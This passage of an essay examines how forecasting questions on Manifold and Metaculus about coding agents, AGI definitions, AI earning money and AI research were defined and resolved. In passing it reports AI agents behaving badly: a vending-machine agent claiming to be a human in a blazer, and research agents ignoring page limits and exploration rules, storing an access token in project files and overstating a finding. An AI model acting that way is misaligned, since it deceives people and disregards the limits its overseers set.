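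There is reason to be careful with Ian's reports, because he held YES and had little incentive to post an agent's failures. The third trial is the best evidence among them. Ian had proposed the delete button in advance, and by his account Grugett had agreed that it was a suitable feature, so Ian couldn't have picked it only after seeing it work. He had also proposed a button for tipping commenters, but the discussion contains no result for it.

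Three successes in a row would be far too few to establish Grugett's 90% success rate. Supporting that rate with 95% confidence takes 29 in a row, and three rule out only rates below about 37%. But Grugett had a much larger informal sample, since he had worked on coding agents almost every day for a year. He wrote that lingering technical problems had made roughly 5–10% of Codebuff's tasks fail, which would put even his own product close to the 90% threshold.

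### "The case for either"

After the market closed, Grugett chose Claude Code as the best agent that wasn't his own and gave it one task, which was to build a new agent template for Codebuff's system. It succeeded, and he resolved the question YES on July 4, 2025. Manifold was built on the idea that creators may judge their own markets, but Grugett also sold products of the kind he was judging, and the code belonged to his new company.

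The trader VitorBosshard was surprised, because a template sounded to him like a small piece of code, perhaps only the second of Grugett's levels. He asked for two or three better examples. Grugett agreed that the answer wasn't obviously YES and pointed to ian's delete button, which had changed about 200 lines in nine files. VitorBosshard then accepted that the discussion contained several complete features. Grugett had run the final test himself, as CalibratedNeutral wanted, but the trial he cited to defend the resolution was by the largest YES holder.

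He wrote that the resolution depended on the definition of "small feature" and that "you can make the case for either", though he thought YES was the better answer. In his experience, agents consistently succeeded at such tasks after one or two rounds of feedback, but they usually failed at tasks that needed significant design. Even their small features often duplicated code or ignored patterns used elsewhere in the project. He felt he had to choose between YES and NO, although Manifold lets creators resolve a market to a percentage, which seems suitable for a question where either answer was defensible.

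### Why the stronger systems got the NO

In January 2026, AdamK argued for YES based on Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic hadn't released when Grugett tested Claude Code. Nobody in either discussion suggested that coding agents had become worse between the two dates.

The outcomes differed mainly because vluzko's task was larger. A small feature is one item in a junior programmer's week, and Grugett chose and described his himself. An agent that completes 90% of such features would complete ten in a row only about 35% of the time, assuming independent failures. A new graduate might not do better, but she can usually tell her manager which task is going badly, and vluzko wanted to hand over the whole workload and look only at the results.

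The creators also judged the agents against different baselines. Grugett compared them with MentatBot's failed pull request and was impressed by a year of progress. Vluzko compared Claude Code with a person he could hire, a standard by which progress doesn't count until the AI is nearly as good as that person. A trader in Grugett's market had declined to bet much because he thought expectations would change at least as fast as capabilities. By January 2026, a programmer could take for granted what Grugett had celebrated in July and notice mainly what the agent still couldn't do.

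Programmers were still divided then. In January 2026, Willison forecast in *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends* that within a year it would become undeniable that language models write good code, and he thought some people were still convinced that they couldn't. Vluzko, who called the standard "incredibly close", wasn't one of them. Both creators thought the agents were close to the threshold, and a slightly more generous vluzko or a slightly stricter Grugett could have given the opposite answer about the same agents.

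## "Economically valuable" work and questions about earning money

Grugett and vluzko each compared an agent with one kind of worker. OpenAI's charter of April 2018 set a broader standard, defining artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A Manifold question with about 1,800 traders used this definition, and people were still arguing in 2026 about whether AI had met it. Other question writers asked instead whether an AI could make a certain amount of money.

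### What the charter leaves open

To apply the charter's definition, a resolver needs a list of work and a way to add it up. Suppose people in a small economy do 1,000 tasks, 600 at a desk and 400 that are physical or in person. Desk work takes up 35% of all working hours and pays $50 an hour, while the rest pays $25. An AI system outperforms people at all the desk work and nothing else.

| How the resolver weighs the work | Share the system does better | Is that "most"? |
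|---|---|---|
| By number of tasks | 60% | Yes |
| By hours | 35% | No |
| By wages | 52% | Yes |
| By wages, desk work only | 100% | Yes |

The third row comes from

0.35 × 50 / (0.35 × 50 + 0.65 × 25) = 17.50 / 33.75 ≈ 0.52.

The words "economically valuable" perhaps favor paid work over unpaid work that is also valuable, such as raising a child. The charter doesn't exclude physical work. METR's *AGI*, a short guide to definitions of the term, does exclude it, but requires expert-level work on projects that last months.

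"Most" could also mean much more than half. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd thinks OpenAI's definition requires that an employer would prefer an AI to a human for almost any job. On that reading, the system in the example would fail whether the resolver counted tasks, hours or wages, and would pass only if the resolver left out physical work.

The result also depends on when the resolver measures wages. If companies start using the system, wages for desk work may fall. If desk work paid $10 an hour and hours stayed the same, it would account for only about 18% of all wages (3.50/19.75). The system would no longer pass when measured by wages, even though it hadn't become any worse. Counting hours instead has the same problem, because office workers who lose their jobs may move into work the system can't do. A question writer could use the wages of a fixed year, but after a few decades the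 system might pass by excelling at jobs that hardly exist anymore.

It is also unclear whether a system has to do the work or only be able to do it. A program could outperform accountants in a test even if no company were allowed to use it. Todd's version depends on what employers would choose, so cost and trust matter. The charter also refers to "systems", so a thousand specialized programs might qualify together even if none of them is general.

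### Ball and Cotra on Claude Opus 4.5

In the last days of 2025, some technology commentators on X decided that AGI had arrived. According to RealClearBooks' *A Conflict of AI Visions* (2026), they were reacting to a series of updates that let Claude Code complete complex programming tasks more reliably and with less supervision. It looked to them like a general system that could do almost any work people do on a computer. The policy writer Dean Ball claimed that Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition.

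Ajeya Cotra, who edits a newsletter about the future of AI, disagreed. In *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026), posted on January 5, she wrote that people did several useful cognitive tasks that Opus 4.5 couldn't yet do, such as running a vending machine at a profit.

Cotra also quoted Wikipedia's definition, which covers virtually all cognitive tasks, and her example works better against that. A single failure is enough to rule out "virtually all" but not "most", and few people manage vending machines for a living. But she also gave a more general reason in a footnote. AI agents were worse than people at learning on the job and at flexible long-term memory, so they failed more often at long, open-ended projects. That weakness would affect most jobs, including most desk jobs.

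In the same footnote, Cotra accepted that agents were surpassing human experts at one-shot tasks. So she and Ball could have agreed on nearly everything Opus 4.5 could do and still disagreed about the definition. Ball's claim is at least arguable if "work" means separate computer tasks of a few hours, but Cotra was right if it means holding a job for months. Her reading seems more natural, because employers mostly pay people to hold jobs. Her vending machine example also fits the charter's words "highly autonomous", since the owner of a vending machine doesn't want to have to think about it.

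Cotra didn't consider this the most interesting argument to have, and she tries to avoid the term AGI. She proposed a different milestone, a population of AI systems that could keep running and copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. She thought such a population might exist within five years, and more likely than not within ten. She saw it as an advantage that this milestone requires more than ability, since AI systems would already have to be operating robots, power plants and chip factories.

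Her milestone makes the stakes much clearer, but it would be a difficult forecasting question because nobody can remove the humans to check. She expected a period in which people still did a few jobs and nobody knew how replaceable they were, and a resolver would have to decide during that period.

### Whether OpenAI would claim or hint at AGI

A question writer can leave the definition of AGI to OpenAI and ask only whether the company claims to have met it. Manifold's *Will OpenAI hint at or claim to have AGI by 2025 end?* was open by November 2023, when a trader commented on it. Its creator, firstuserhere, copied the definition from OpenAI's charter into the criteria and would have followed any change the company's board made to it. The charter still had the same wording in August 2026, although heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) found less emphasis on AGI in the principles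 OpenAI published that April.

The word "hint" was harder to interpret than the definition. OpenAI had announced that its board would determine when it had attained AGI, and that Microsoft's licenses would not cover AGI. Firstuserhere reasoned that OpenAI might privately conclude it had AGI, and that outsiders could infer this if OpenAI withheld a specific system from Microsoft. Firstuserhere would count that as a hint as long as the partnership otherwise stayed about the same. Firstuserhere planned to judge hints subjectively and promised not to trade.

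A trader called alextes sold his whole position over this clause, because withholding a technology doesn't show that it can replace most human workers. In Manifold's comments, firstuserhere explained that an exclusion would count only if OpenAI made it because the system met its definition of AGI, and that the criteria would change if OpenAI began excluding systems for other reasons. Alextes was satisfied and bought NO again.

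Other traders worried instead that OpenAI's executives might declare AGI to get out of a contract, whatever they thought of their system. One trader argued that the market should clearly not resolve YES in that case, and another complained that the hint clause allowed it. In December 2024 the press reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had a financial definition of AGI based on $100 billion in profits. A company could earn that much by selling tools that help human workers, without building anything highly autonomous. An exclusion under such a contract would resemble the hint described in the criteria, but OpenAI would not be claiming to have met the charter's definition.

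By then firstuserhere had deleted the account, so nobody could keep the promise to change the criteria. In Manifold's January 2025 discussion, a trader wrote that everyone was now betting on what a moderator would think the creator, or perhaps most of the traders, had taken the market to mean, and asked the moderators to share their thinking. Another trader suggested auctioning off markets whose owners had left. The moderators would have to cancel the market unless three of them agreed on how to interpret it.

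The probability rose from 24% on December 15, 2024, to 33% on January 17, 2025. Between those dates, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which had a strong result on a test named ARC-AGI, and some traders thought the announcement itself might be a hint. Somebody also added the words "read description" to the market's headline. Rumors then spread that OpenAI had secretly achieved AGI, and Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations*, reported on January 20 that OpenAI's chief executive had denied them. The market was at 22% on Manifold a month later and at 19% on July 12, 2025, the date of the last archived copy, which shows neither the outcome nor who decided it.

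Metaculus' *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI* resolved NO, which suggests that the "claim" half failed. The "hint" half is harder to guess, because OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that Microsoft now owned 27% of the company. Firstuserhere's example had assumed that the partnership would stay "more or less the same structurally", so even a clear exclusion after the restructuring might not have counted.

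A question about whether a company will say something is much easier to resolve. Manifold's *Will OpenAI say GPT-5 is AGI?* depended only on what OpenAI announced when it released the model, and it resolved NO on August 8, 2025, a day after the release. Readers can learn little about GPT-5 from that result, because OpenAI's contract with Microsoft gave it reasons both to overstate and to understate what the model could do.

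### Ten thousand dollars from a hundred

Measuring the money earned seems to solve these problems, since anyone can read a bank balance and customers decide what is valuable. One Manifold question in the table of early questions was whether an AI would autonomously earn more than $10,000 by 2026, starting with no more than $100 and an internet connection. The instruction given to the AI had to be about as abstract as "go and earn money". The question's opening date is unknown.

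The creator had to exclude luck as well as financial trading. In a fair game, a player who starts with $100 has at most about a 1% chance of reaching $10,100, however cleverly she bets. But if 100 agents try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63,

and with 300 agents it is about 95%. They would risk $30,000 between them, and the owner could publish only the winner's account. When a trader asked about 100 AIs placing sports bets, the reply on Manifold was that this wouldn't count, for the same reason that trading bots wouldn't.

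The rule excludes any activity where it is easy to deploy many agents and some will earn a lot by chance. For example, a thousand agents could each open a T-shirt shop for $100, and one might sell a lot because its joke went viral. The rule may exclude too much, because running another copy of a program is always easy and a strict resolver could reject most internet businesses on that basis. Requiring the owner to disclose how many agents had tried would have been simpler.

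Forecasts look very different when the question lets an agent make its profit by betting. Manifold's *Will an AI agent run a profitable (>10% ROI) prediction market portfolio* was at 88% in February 2026. The agent must earn that return across at least ten markets by the end of the year, and play money counts. The question's creator claims to be an AI agent. So many agents were betting by February that one of them would probably meet the standard even if none had any skill.

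The rules on human help are less carefully written than those on luck. The criteria forbid direct human intervention. A trader asked whether a person could sign contracts where the law requires it, and to what extent the AI could hire people, for example to handle physical objects. The full answer was "Yes", which allows the signatures but leaves the extent of the hiring unclear. An agent could reach $10,000 by offering a freelancer a commission to choose the product, find the customers and set the price, in which case the result would mainly be evidence of the freelancer's business skill.

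The criteria also require voluntary transactions, which rules out theft, and confirmation that the earner is an AI. They are vague about the cost of the model and computer an agent needs to run. If its owner pays $15,000 for computing and the agent earns $11,000, the agent may have met the criteria despite a net loss of $4,000. If computing counts as one of the forbidden "additional resources", the agent has to pay for it from its initial $100, and hardly any agents could afford to start.

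Gifts are a more awkward case because an AI that tries to earn a living attracts curious onlookers, who may give it money. Suppose an agent takes in $12,000 by the deadline, $4,000 from selling posters and $8,000 in gifts. It spends $2,500 on printing and advertising, and its owner pays $1,000 for computing.

| What the resolver counts | Amount | More than $10,000? |
|---|---|---|
| Everything received | $12,000 | Yes |
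| Everything received, less printing and advertising | $9,500 | No |
| Sales | $4,000 | No |
| Sales, less printing and advertising | $1,500 | No |
| Sales, less all costs | $500 | No |

NO seems the better answer, because people don't usually say that someone earned a gift, and the criteria mention transactions with another party, which suggests an exchange. One can argue for YES on the grounds that every gift was voluntary and the creator ruled out only theft, trading and luck. A resolver who chose NO would have to explain the decision to traders who had read those exclusions as a complete list.

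If the onlookers had instead bought 200 posters at $40 each, the $8,000 would have been sales. But if the same poster from an unknown human seller would fetch $5, the agent's work would have been worth only $1,000 to those customers, and they would have paid the other $7,000 for the novelty of buying from an AI. The creator allowed the AI to operate under a pseudonym. Requiring one until the deadline would have removed most of this novelty value, because customers wouldn't have known that an AI was selling the posters.

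About two weeks before the deadline, 52 traders still gave YES an 11% chance. No archived copy shows how the question resolved.

### A million dollars from a hundred thousand

The larger question comes from Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who was running Inflection AI in 2023. The original Turing test measures whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation. Suleyman thought chatbots could pass it by imitation, so he proposed a "modern Turing test" of whether an AI could run a business. The AI would research and design a product, deal with manufacturers, negotiate contracts and organize the marketing. A person could still approve some steps, open the bank account and sign documents.

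Reports of Suleyman's proposal differ on how much money the AI must make. Fortune (2023) wrote that it must turn $100,000 into $1 million, a gain of $900,000. The Decoder described a $1 million profit, which would leave the AI with $1.1 million. In an article that July, Suleyman's own instruction was to "go make $1 million" on a retail web platform in a few months with a $100,000 investment. That $1 million could even refer to sales. A shop that keeps 5% of its sales as profit makes $50,000 on $1 million of sales, and would have to sell $20 million worth of goods to make a $1 million profit.

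The Manifold question was based on net income and required a credible article, paper or company post by August 2026. Its criteria quote Suleyman's article, so the question can't have opened before July 14, 2023. The headline repeats "a few months", but the criteria allow 12 months. Because the article, paper or post had to appear by August 2026, a business that needed all 12 months had to start by about August 2025.

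This creator handled human help better than the creator of the $10,000 question. The AI may employ people, hire contractors or use volunteers, but it must make the final decisions. For example, it can hire a designer as long as it decides whether the design is good enough for the product. The system's owners may do whatever the law requires a human to do. The freelancer who makes all the choices would therefore disqualify the AI, unless the AI at least approved each of his proposals. It's unclear how much thought an approval would need.

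There is no rule about luck, perhaps because the retail platform already excludes betting. Still, turning $100,000 into $1.1 million takes much less luck than turning $100 into $10,100. In a fair game, the chance of turning $100,000 into $1.1 million is at most 1 in 11, so a company with $1 million to risk could run ten shops with $100,000 each and hope that one succeeds.

Eleven traders put the probability at 15% in April 2025, and no archived copy shows an outcome. Metaculus opened its own version on April 26, 2024. The headline included Suleyman's instruction, and the deadline was the end of 2029. The community prediction from 57 forecasters was 16.3%, but the middle half of their forecasts ranged from 3% to 30%.

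### Agents that run real businesses

By 2026 Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup, was running such experiments, giving AI agents real businesses to see where they fail. Its first was a vending machine in Anthropic's office. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) recounts that the agent lost money at first, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer and let employees talk it into steep discounts. Another machine went bankrupt after Wall Street Journal reporters manipulated the agent into giving away its stock.

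In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop run by an AI agent called Luna. The company gave Luna $100,000 and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the books, candles and games, designed the logo and hired two people. The founders signed the lease and helped with permits, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). A forecasting question that lets humans do what the law requires a human to do would probably allow this help. Luna forgot to schedule anyone for opening day, but reached an employee in time.

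Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reported that Luna was down $62,000 after four months. Luna had approved every request for time off, including some that forced the shop to close. One employee said she had to "boss the boss" because Luna forgot things. The newest report, from September, is Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), a repost of an SFGate article whose headline mentions a lack of customers and fast losses.

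A second agent, Mona, has run a café in Stockholm since mid-April. Two headlines published three days apart in May give opposite impressions of it. PYMNTS ran *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026), while Landymore's *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (2026) reported sales of $5,700 and more than $16,000 spent from a budget of $21,000. Mona had set up the electricity and obtained a permit for outdoor seating, but had also ordered canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used and 3,000 rubber gloves. Sales of $5,700 in a few weeks could be a good start for a new café, and part of the spending went on setting it up. Even so, a question about sales would have given a different impression of the same month than a question about net income.

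Neither business meets the criteria of either Manifold question:

| Criterion | Andon Market | Stockholm café |
|---|---|---|
| Starts with at most $100 | No | No |
| Starts with at most $100,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Sells on a retail web platform | No | No |
| AI makes the business decisions | Mostly | Mostly |
| Reported result | $62,000 down after four months | Over $16,000 of the budget gone in the first month |

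Even the "Yes" for Luna's starting money is generous. Rent is $7,500 a month for three years, or $270,000 in total, and Andon Labs guarantees the employees' pay and steps in when needed. A business with only Luna's $100,000 could not have made those commitments. If Andon Labs pays any wages from outside Luna's account, the real loss is more than $62,000.

These losses are fairly good evidence that the agents were poor managers, because their scheduling and ordering mistakes are well documented. They are weaker evidence about whether an AI could have earned $10,000 online. Four months' rent comes to $30,000, nearly half of Luna's reported loss. The founders chose the premises and told reporters they didn't expect the shop to be lucrative. An agent selling software or illustrations from a server would not have had to pay rent, order supplies or schedule staff.

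## Research questions: whether a system could do it or has done it

Andon Labs' agents lost money, but another agent might have earned $10,000 online in the same months if somebody had set one up to try. Earning the money would be a demonstrated capability, meaning something a system has publicly done. Several questions about AI research instead concerned what a system could do if someone tried, which is harder to establish.

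The organizers of the AI Forecasting Resolution Council, a group formed to settle such questions, used the board game Othello as an example. Suppose that in 2000 a forecaster predicted that by 2020 a program would play Othello better than any human after learning only from games against itself. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go this way, and the same method would very plausibly have worked for Othello. But according to the organizers, nobody had bothered to build a strong Othello player like that, so the forecast would fail. (Conventional Othello programs had been beating the best humans since the 1990s, which may explain the lack of interest.)

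People can confuse what a system could do with what it has done, even when they score their own predictions. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisits its author's prediction that AIs wouldn't be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After AI systems proved dozens of obscure theorems, the author first decided that the prediction had clearly failed, but then found the matter more ambiguous than expected. An AI can prove a publishable theorem without having published it in a journal.

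When a question is about whether a system could do a task, forecasters don't have to predict whether anyone will try it. However, the resolver then has to judge whether the system could do something that nobody has seen it do.

### Programs that program AIs

Metaculus' "When will AIs program programs that can program AIs?" resolves on the date when an AI system exists that "could (if it chose to!)" build a general-purpose programming system on request. That programming system must itself be able to write "from scratch" a deep-learning system that transcribes human speech. The sentence that sets this condition doesn't specify how accurate the transcriber has to be or how much computing power the AI may use.

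Some Metaculus users commented that AI had already met this condition, and a critic of the question explained why they might be right. Any modern coding model can download a public collection of recorded speech and write a script of under a hundred lines that, with enough computing time, trains a standard neural network to transcribe speech. The AI can build the programmer in much the same way from public collections of code. Training a useful coding model costs far more than most people can afford, but the condition sets no budget limit.

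The AI might build the programmer with even less work by writing a short script that passes requests to an existing coding model, since "from scratch" applies to the transcriber. A resolver could object that this isn't building a programming system. But some commercial coding agents are scaffolding around a model that another company trained, and people still say that the agents' developers built them.

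Other forecasters may read "from scratch" to mean that the AI has to design a new kind of neural network, but that strains the wording. A person can bake a cake from scratch, starting with flour and eggs, without inventing the recipe. Designing a new kind of network would be a much more interesting achievement, though, because such a system could help with research on better networks.

The question's background section fits the stricter reading better. According to that section, an AI able to design a system that can itself design systems could presumably also design upgrades to itself, and might then improve very quickly. The critic replied that this doesn't follow, because building a system to a specification, such as a known network design, is different from working out what to build without one. Self-improvement also requires the new system to be better than the old one. The request in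 the criteria doesn't require this, and a coding model can easily produce an unfamiliar network that runs but performs badly.

The criteria make sense without the background, so Metaculus' exception for older questions doesn't apply, and the looser reading is better supported. That reading also makes the forecast nearly useless, because few people can have wanted to know when an AI would be able to run a standard training script.

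Metaculus doesn't seem to have accepted the looser reading. The question was still open in 2025, when 627 forecasters produced the April 2028 median in the table of early questions. Later evidence is indirect. In June 2026, Metaculus listed a pair of conditional questions on the "Date AIs Capable of Developing AI Software", which appears to be a short title for the same question. One applied only if the US restricted computing power before 2026, and Metaculus annulled it because that didn't happen. The other had not resolved, so the main question was probably still open too. The unresolved question's estimate was April 10, 2027, but the pair had only 12 forecasters, and they may have made their forecasts before the end of 2025.

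The disagreement over "from scratch" makes these medians hard to interpret. Suppose a forecaster gives a 45% chance that Metaculus will accept the loose reading and decide AI has already met the condition. She expects an AI to design a good new network sometime from 2027 through 2034, so she spreads the other 55% evenly over those eight years. Her median is then in September 2027. If she lowers the 45% to 25%, her median moves to about September 2029, although she hasn't changed her mind about AI. If Metaculus accepts the loose reading, it will also have to pick a past date, perhaps several years ago, because the question resolves to the date when such a system first existed.

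A later Manifold question, *When will an AI system complete 3 autonomous self-improvement cycles*, includes the improvement in its criteria. An AI system has to find a change to its own training, design or way of running, make the change, and gain at least 5% on a standard benchmark. It has to do this three times in a row without human intervention, and someone independent has to verify the result. This is much closer to what the Metaculus background describes. But if the gains are relative, three of them raise a score of 60 to only about 69.5 (60 × 1.05³), which need not lead to rapid improvement. Self-improvement that a company keeps secret can also go uncounted.

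Forecasters still use the word "could". In *Import AI 455*, Anthropic's co-founder Clark (2026) wrote about a system that could plausibly build its own successor autonomously. A resolver would have the same difficulty with that forecast unless somebody lets a system try.

### A council that has to be 95% sure

The AI Forecasting Resolution Council was an attempt to make "could" questions answerable. Its members were volunteers with technical expertise in AI, and any forecasting project could ask them for a verdict. Parallel Forecast handled the requests. For the Othello question, the experts would have imagined an experiment with the AI technology of 2020 and a fixed amount of resources. They would have answered YES if they were more than 95% confident that someone running the experiment could create the program.

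The organizers used a similar clause in a question on whether a neural network would score at least 70% on a set of high-school mathematics problems by 2021. The question would resolve YES if there was a credible report of such a score. It would also resolve YES if the council judged that a sufficiently competent laboratory would be 95% likely to succeed if it tried, or that a result on another benchmark was equally impressive. These alternatives meant the question could still resolve YES if researchers lost interest in that set of problems.

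The 95% threshold guards against overenthusiastic experts, but it makes a NO hard to interpret. The question resolves NO even if the council is 90% sure that a laboratory could build the model. In a date question, the threshold delays resolution. If the experts' confidence is 60% in the first year, 85% in the second and 96% in the third, the question resolves in the third year, although they already thought success more likely than not in the first.

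It is also unclear how to apply the threshold to a group. If three members are 99%, 97% and 80% sure, two of them are above the threshold but their average is only 92%. The organizers expected members to vote, and suggested choosing the voters at random for each verdict if the council grew large. Suppose 60% of a large pool of experts would vote YES. The chance that a random panel of three returns a majority for NO is

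0.4³ + 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 0.064 + 0.288 ≈ 0.35.

A forecaster would then lose about a third of the time even if she correctly predicted what most of the experts believed. The organizers saw part of this problem and wanted evaluators whose opinions were harder to predict than the event itself, so that forecasters would study the event.

The experts also have to imagine how much effort goes into the attempt. A laboratory with a billion dollars can do things that an equally competent one with a hundred thousand can't, and "sufficiently competent" doesn't distinguish between them. Despite these problems, *AI safety forecasting questions* (Sempere, 2023) proposed a second resolution council to judge questions for which no source exists.

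### Three routes to a resolution

Metaculus question 5121, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, accepts either a demonstration or a judgment about what a system can do. It opened on August 23, 2020, and can stay open until December 2199. A Manifold market with the same title copies the question and preserves its criteria. A single system has to pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who are trying to identify it as a machine, and assemble a scale model of a Ferrari racing car from written instructions. It also has to do well on two sets of test questions, one on many academic subjects and one on programming.

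The question resolves by whichever of these comes first:

- a direct demonstration that one system meets all the criteria
- a confident, credible statement by the developers that an existing system can meet them
- a majority vote by the question's author and two AI experts whom he chooses in good faith

A demonstration has the same weakness as the Othello forecast, because a company with a very capable system may see no reason to have it build a model car. The criteria reduce this risk by accepting a "sufficiently similar" demonstration, but then somebody has to judge what is similar enough. The Turing test criterion includes the word "reliably", yet a single demonstration is sufficient. These could be consistent if the demonstration involved many judges, since each conversation would be a separate trial. But the criteria don't require any particular number of judges, so "reliably" may not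 add a requirement.

If the developers' statement is accepted, nobody has to build the car. But developers may gain from exaggerating, and someone has to decide whether to believe them. Outsiders have little basis for calling the statement credible unless they can test the system, in which case they hardly need the statement.

In 5121, the committee's vote is enough by itself, even without a demonstration or a statement. In an earlier Metaculus question, *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised*, the author and two experts would vote only if people disagreed about whether a system had met the criteria. The author in 5121 appoints both of the other members, so he needs to persuade only one person he picked himself. The committee also depends on his being available, and the question could remain open for more than a century after his death.

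One clause sets the resolution date as the first date on which a public report describes the system and its capabilities, so a committee cannot resolve the question on the basis of a secret system. The question about programs that program AIs requires only that such a program "exists", so a system hidden inside a laboratory could count.

The criteria have probably changed since 2020. Manifold has a version that requires at least 75% on every academic subject and 90% on average. Longterm Wiki's *When Will the First General AI System Be Devised*, which saved the Metaculus page as it stood on February 26, 2026, lists only the 90% average. A system that averaged 92% but got 70% in one subject would fail the first version and pass the second.

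According to the stored copies, the community's median was April 2030 in February 2025 and April 2033 a year later, even though AI systems had improved considerably in between. Some forecasters may have become more skeptical about general intelligence, and others may have been thinking about the model car.

A system could also meet all the criteria and still not seem general to people. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* depends on whether its creator will feel comfortable using the word "general" for the system that resolves Metaculus question 5121. The creator worried that a rigid model that couldn't develop new capabilities on its own might qualify. In April 2026, the market's probability that the criteria would turn out too weak was 76%, though only seven people had traded.

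### Resolving to one person's credence

Jacob Pfau tried a different remedy in Manifold's *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?* The question was whether an AI system, with any amount of scaffolding, would outperform the Metaculus community prediction before 2026. If nobody showed this in time, and no negative result came out in the last quarter of 2025, Pfau would resolve the market to his personal probability that an existing AI system could do it.

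After trading had begun, he proposed a definition of "could" and gave traders a week to object. A pre-2026 AI would count if one engineer could, in four months, fine-tune (train further) and scaffold it to beat the community's average Brier score over all binary questions on Metaculus. This gives the question a clear advantage over the others because it limits how much work the resolver has to imagine, but it doesn't limit the computing power or specify how good the engineer is.

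One trader who bought NO commented that the task seemed possible in principle but might not be done in practice. That belief is a good reason to buy NO in an ordinary market, but it may be a reason to buy YES in Pfau's, because if nobody attempts the task, the market resolves to a high percentage as long as Pfau also thinks it is possible.

The price combines the chance of a public success with traders' guesses about Pfau's opinion. If *a* is the chance of a success, *b* the chance of a negative result that resolves the market NO, and *c* the credence that traders expect from Pfau otherwise, the price should be

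*a* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*c*.

In December 2025, the Manifold market was at 51%. That price fits traders who saw a 15% chance of success and a 25% chance of a negative result, and expected a credence of 60% otherwise (0.15 + 0.60 × 0.60). It also fits traders who put both chances at 40% and expected a credence of 55% otherwise (0.40 + 0.20 × 0.55). The chance of a public success is more than twice as high in the second case, and an outsider can't tell which case is closer to what traders believed.

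A bigger weakness is that nothing checks Pfau's credence. If he resolves the market to 70%, a trader who expected 70% does well even if no engineer could have done it. Pfau had promised not to trade, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, though he later wrote that he regretted the promise.

He also had little direct evidence. One trader thought a bot by the company Mantic was getting close to the community forecast. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that Metaculus' professional forecasters still beat individual bots in May 2026. But the professionals' forecasts are separate from the community prediction, and the bots people entered may not be the best that an engineer could build in four months. The archived copies don't show how the market resolved.

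### Intern-level engineering

In June 2024, vluzko opened Manifold's *AI for AI 1* (2024), a market on when an AI would be able to do "intern-level" machine-learning engineering. By this he meant, roughly, a model he could use instead of hiring an intern. Traders in his market on entry-level coders learned only at the end that he was judging by his own experience, but here he said so at the start. He also gave himself a month to revise the criteria in response to feedback.

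He also listed what he did and didn't expect the model to do. It should be able to turn a paper into a rough program that runs, try different settings for an existing model, and compare two methods. It doesn't have to invent new algorithms, speed up code for particular chips, or manage complicated training across many machines. Most items on the list are small enough for vluzko to try himself in a day or two, so he can test what a model could do instead of guessing, which neither the council nor Pfau could do as easily.

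In May 2026, the option for January 1, 2026, was still unresolved and trading at 75%. The options are cumulative, and the one for the start of 2027 was at 78%. Taken literally, these prices implied only a 3% chance that such a model would first appear during 2026. Traders were mostly uncertain about whether vluzko would decide that one had already appeared in 2025.

### Two unpublished research questions

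An experiment from the summer of 2026 provides a rough test of vluzko's list. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave two AI agents one question each, taken from the center of a research paper that was not yet public. One question was about the personas of language models and how to control them, and the other was about detecting when a table of data differs too much from the data a model relies on. Both agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, and extra money to rent processors. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

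The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 out of 6 for the first and 1 out of 6 for the second. The agents had still done all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and assembled complete papers. People fixed a bug in the scaffolding, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable draft.

| What vluzko expects from an intern-level model | What the agents did |
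|---|---|
| Turn a paper into a rough program that runs | One wrote its own versions of earlier methods |
| Experiment with a model's settings | Ran hundreds of experiments, but the report doesn't single these out |
| Make graphs of training progress | Unclear (one paper had no figures in its main text) |
| Compare two methods | Yes, and one comparison overturned an agent's main claim |
| Avoid trivial mistakes, such as testing on the training data | No such mistake reported, but experts criticized hand-picked examples and a possibly circular measure |

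By this list, the agents look roughly like interns. They might still fail vluzko's general test of whether they could replace an intern, because Kirgis and colleagues found that they ignored page limits and rules about how long to explore, and that one agent saved an access token (a kind of password) in the project's files. The experiment also can't settle the January 1, 2026 option, because Anthropic released Opus 4.8 after that date.

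The agents did much worse at the work vluzko had left off his list. Their first ideas were reasonable and resembled the original authors' early approaches, but the agents abandoned them after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried several ways to build a detector, failed, and wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist, which one of the original authors called "a huge leap". When AI reviewers found fundamental problems, the agents mostly added caveats, and both stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.

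A question that lists a researcher's abilities could miss the agents' main failure, which was in deciding which ideas deserved a better test and when to start over. Manifold's *When will AI be better than humans at AI research?* requires an AI "capable of" everything a current AI researcher does, including having new ideas, brainstorming with coworkers, writing code and writing papers. The list doesn't mention either kind of decision, and the agents had ideas, wrote code and produced papers, so a lenient resolver could count most of it as met. The market's title does require the AI to be better than humans, which these agents clearly weren't.

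A failed attempt is better evidence about what a system could do than no attempt, but it isn't conclusive. Two rejections, treated as independent trials, rule out only success rates above about 78%, at 95% confidence. Before the runs, twelve collaborators gave a median 30% chance that the agents would produce a paper worth at least a weak acceptance. If that was the true rate for each paper, both would fail about half the time (0.7² = 0.49).

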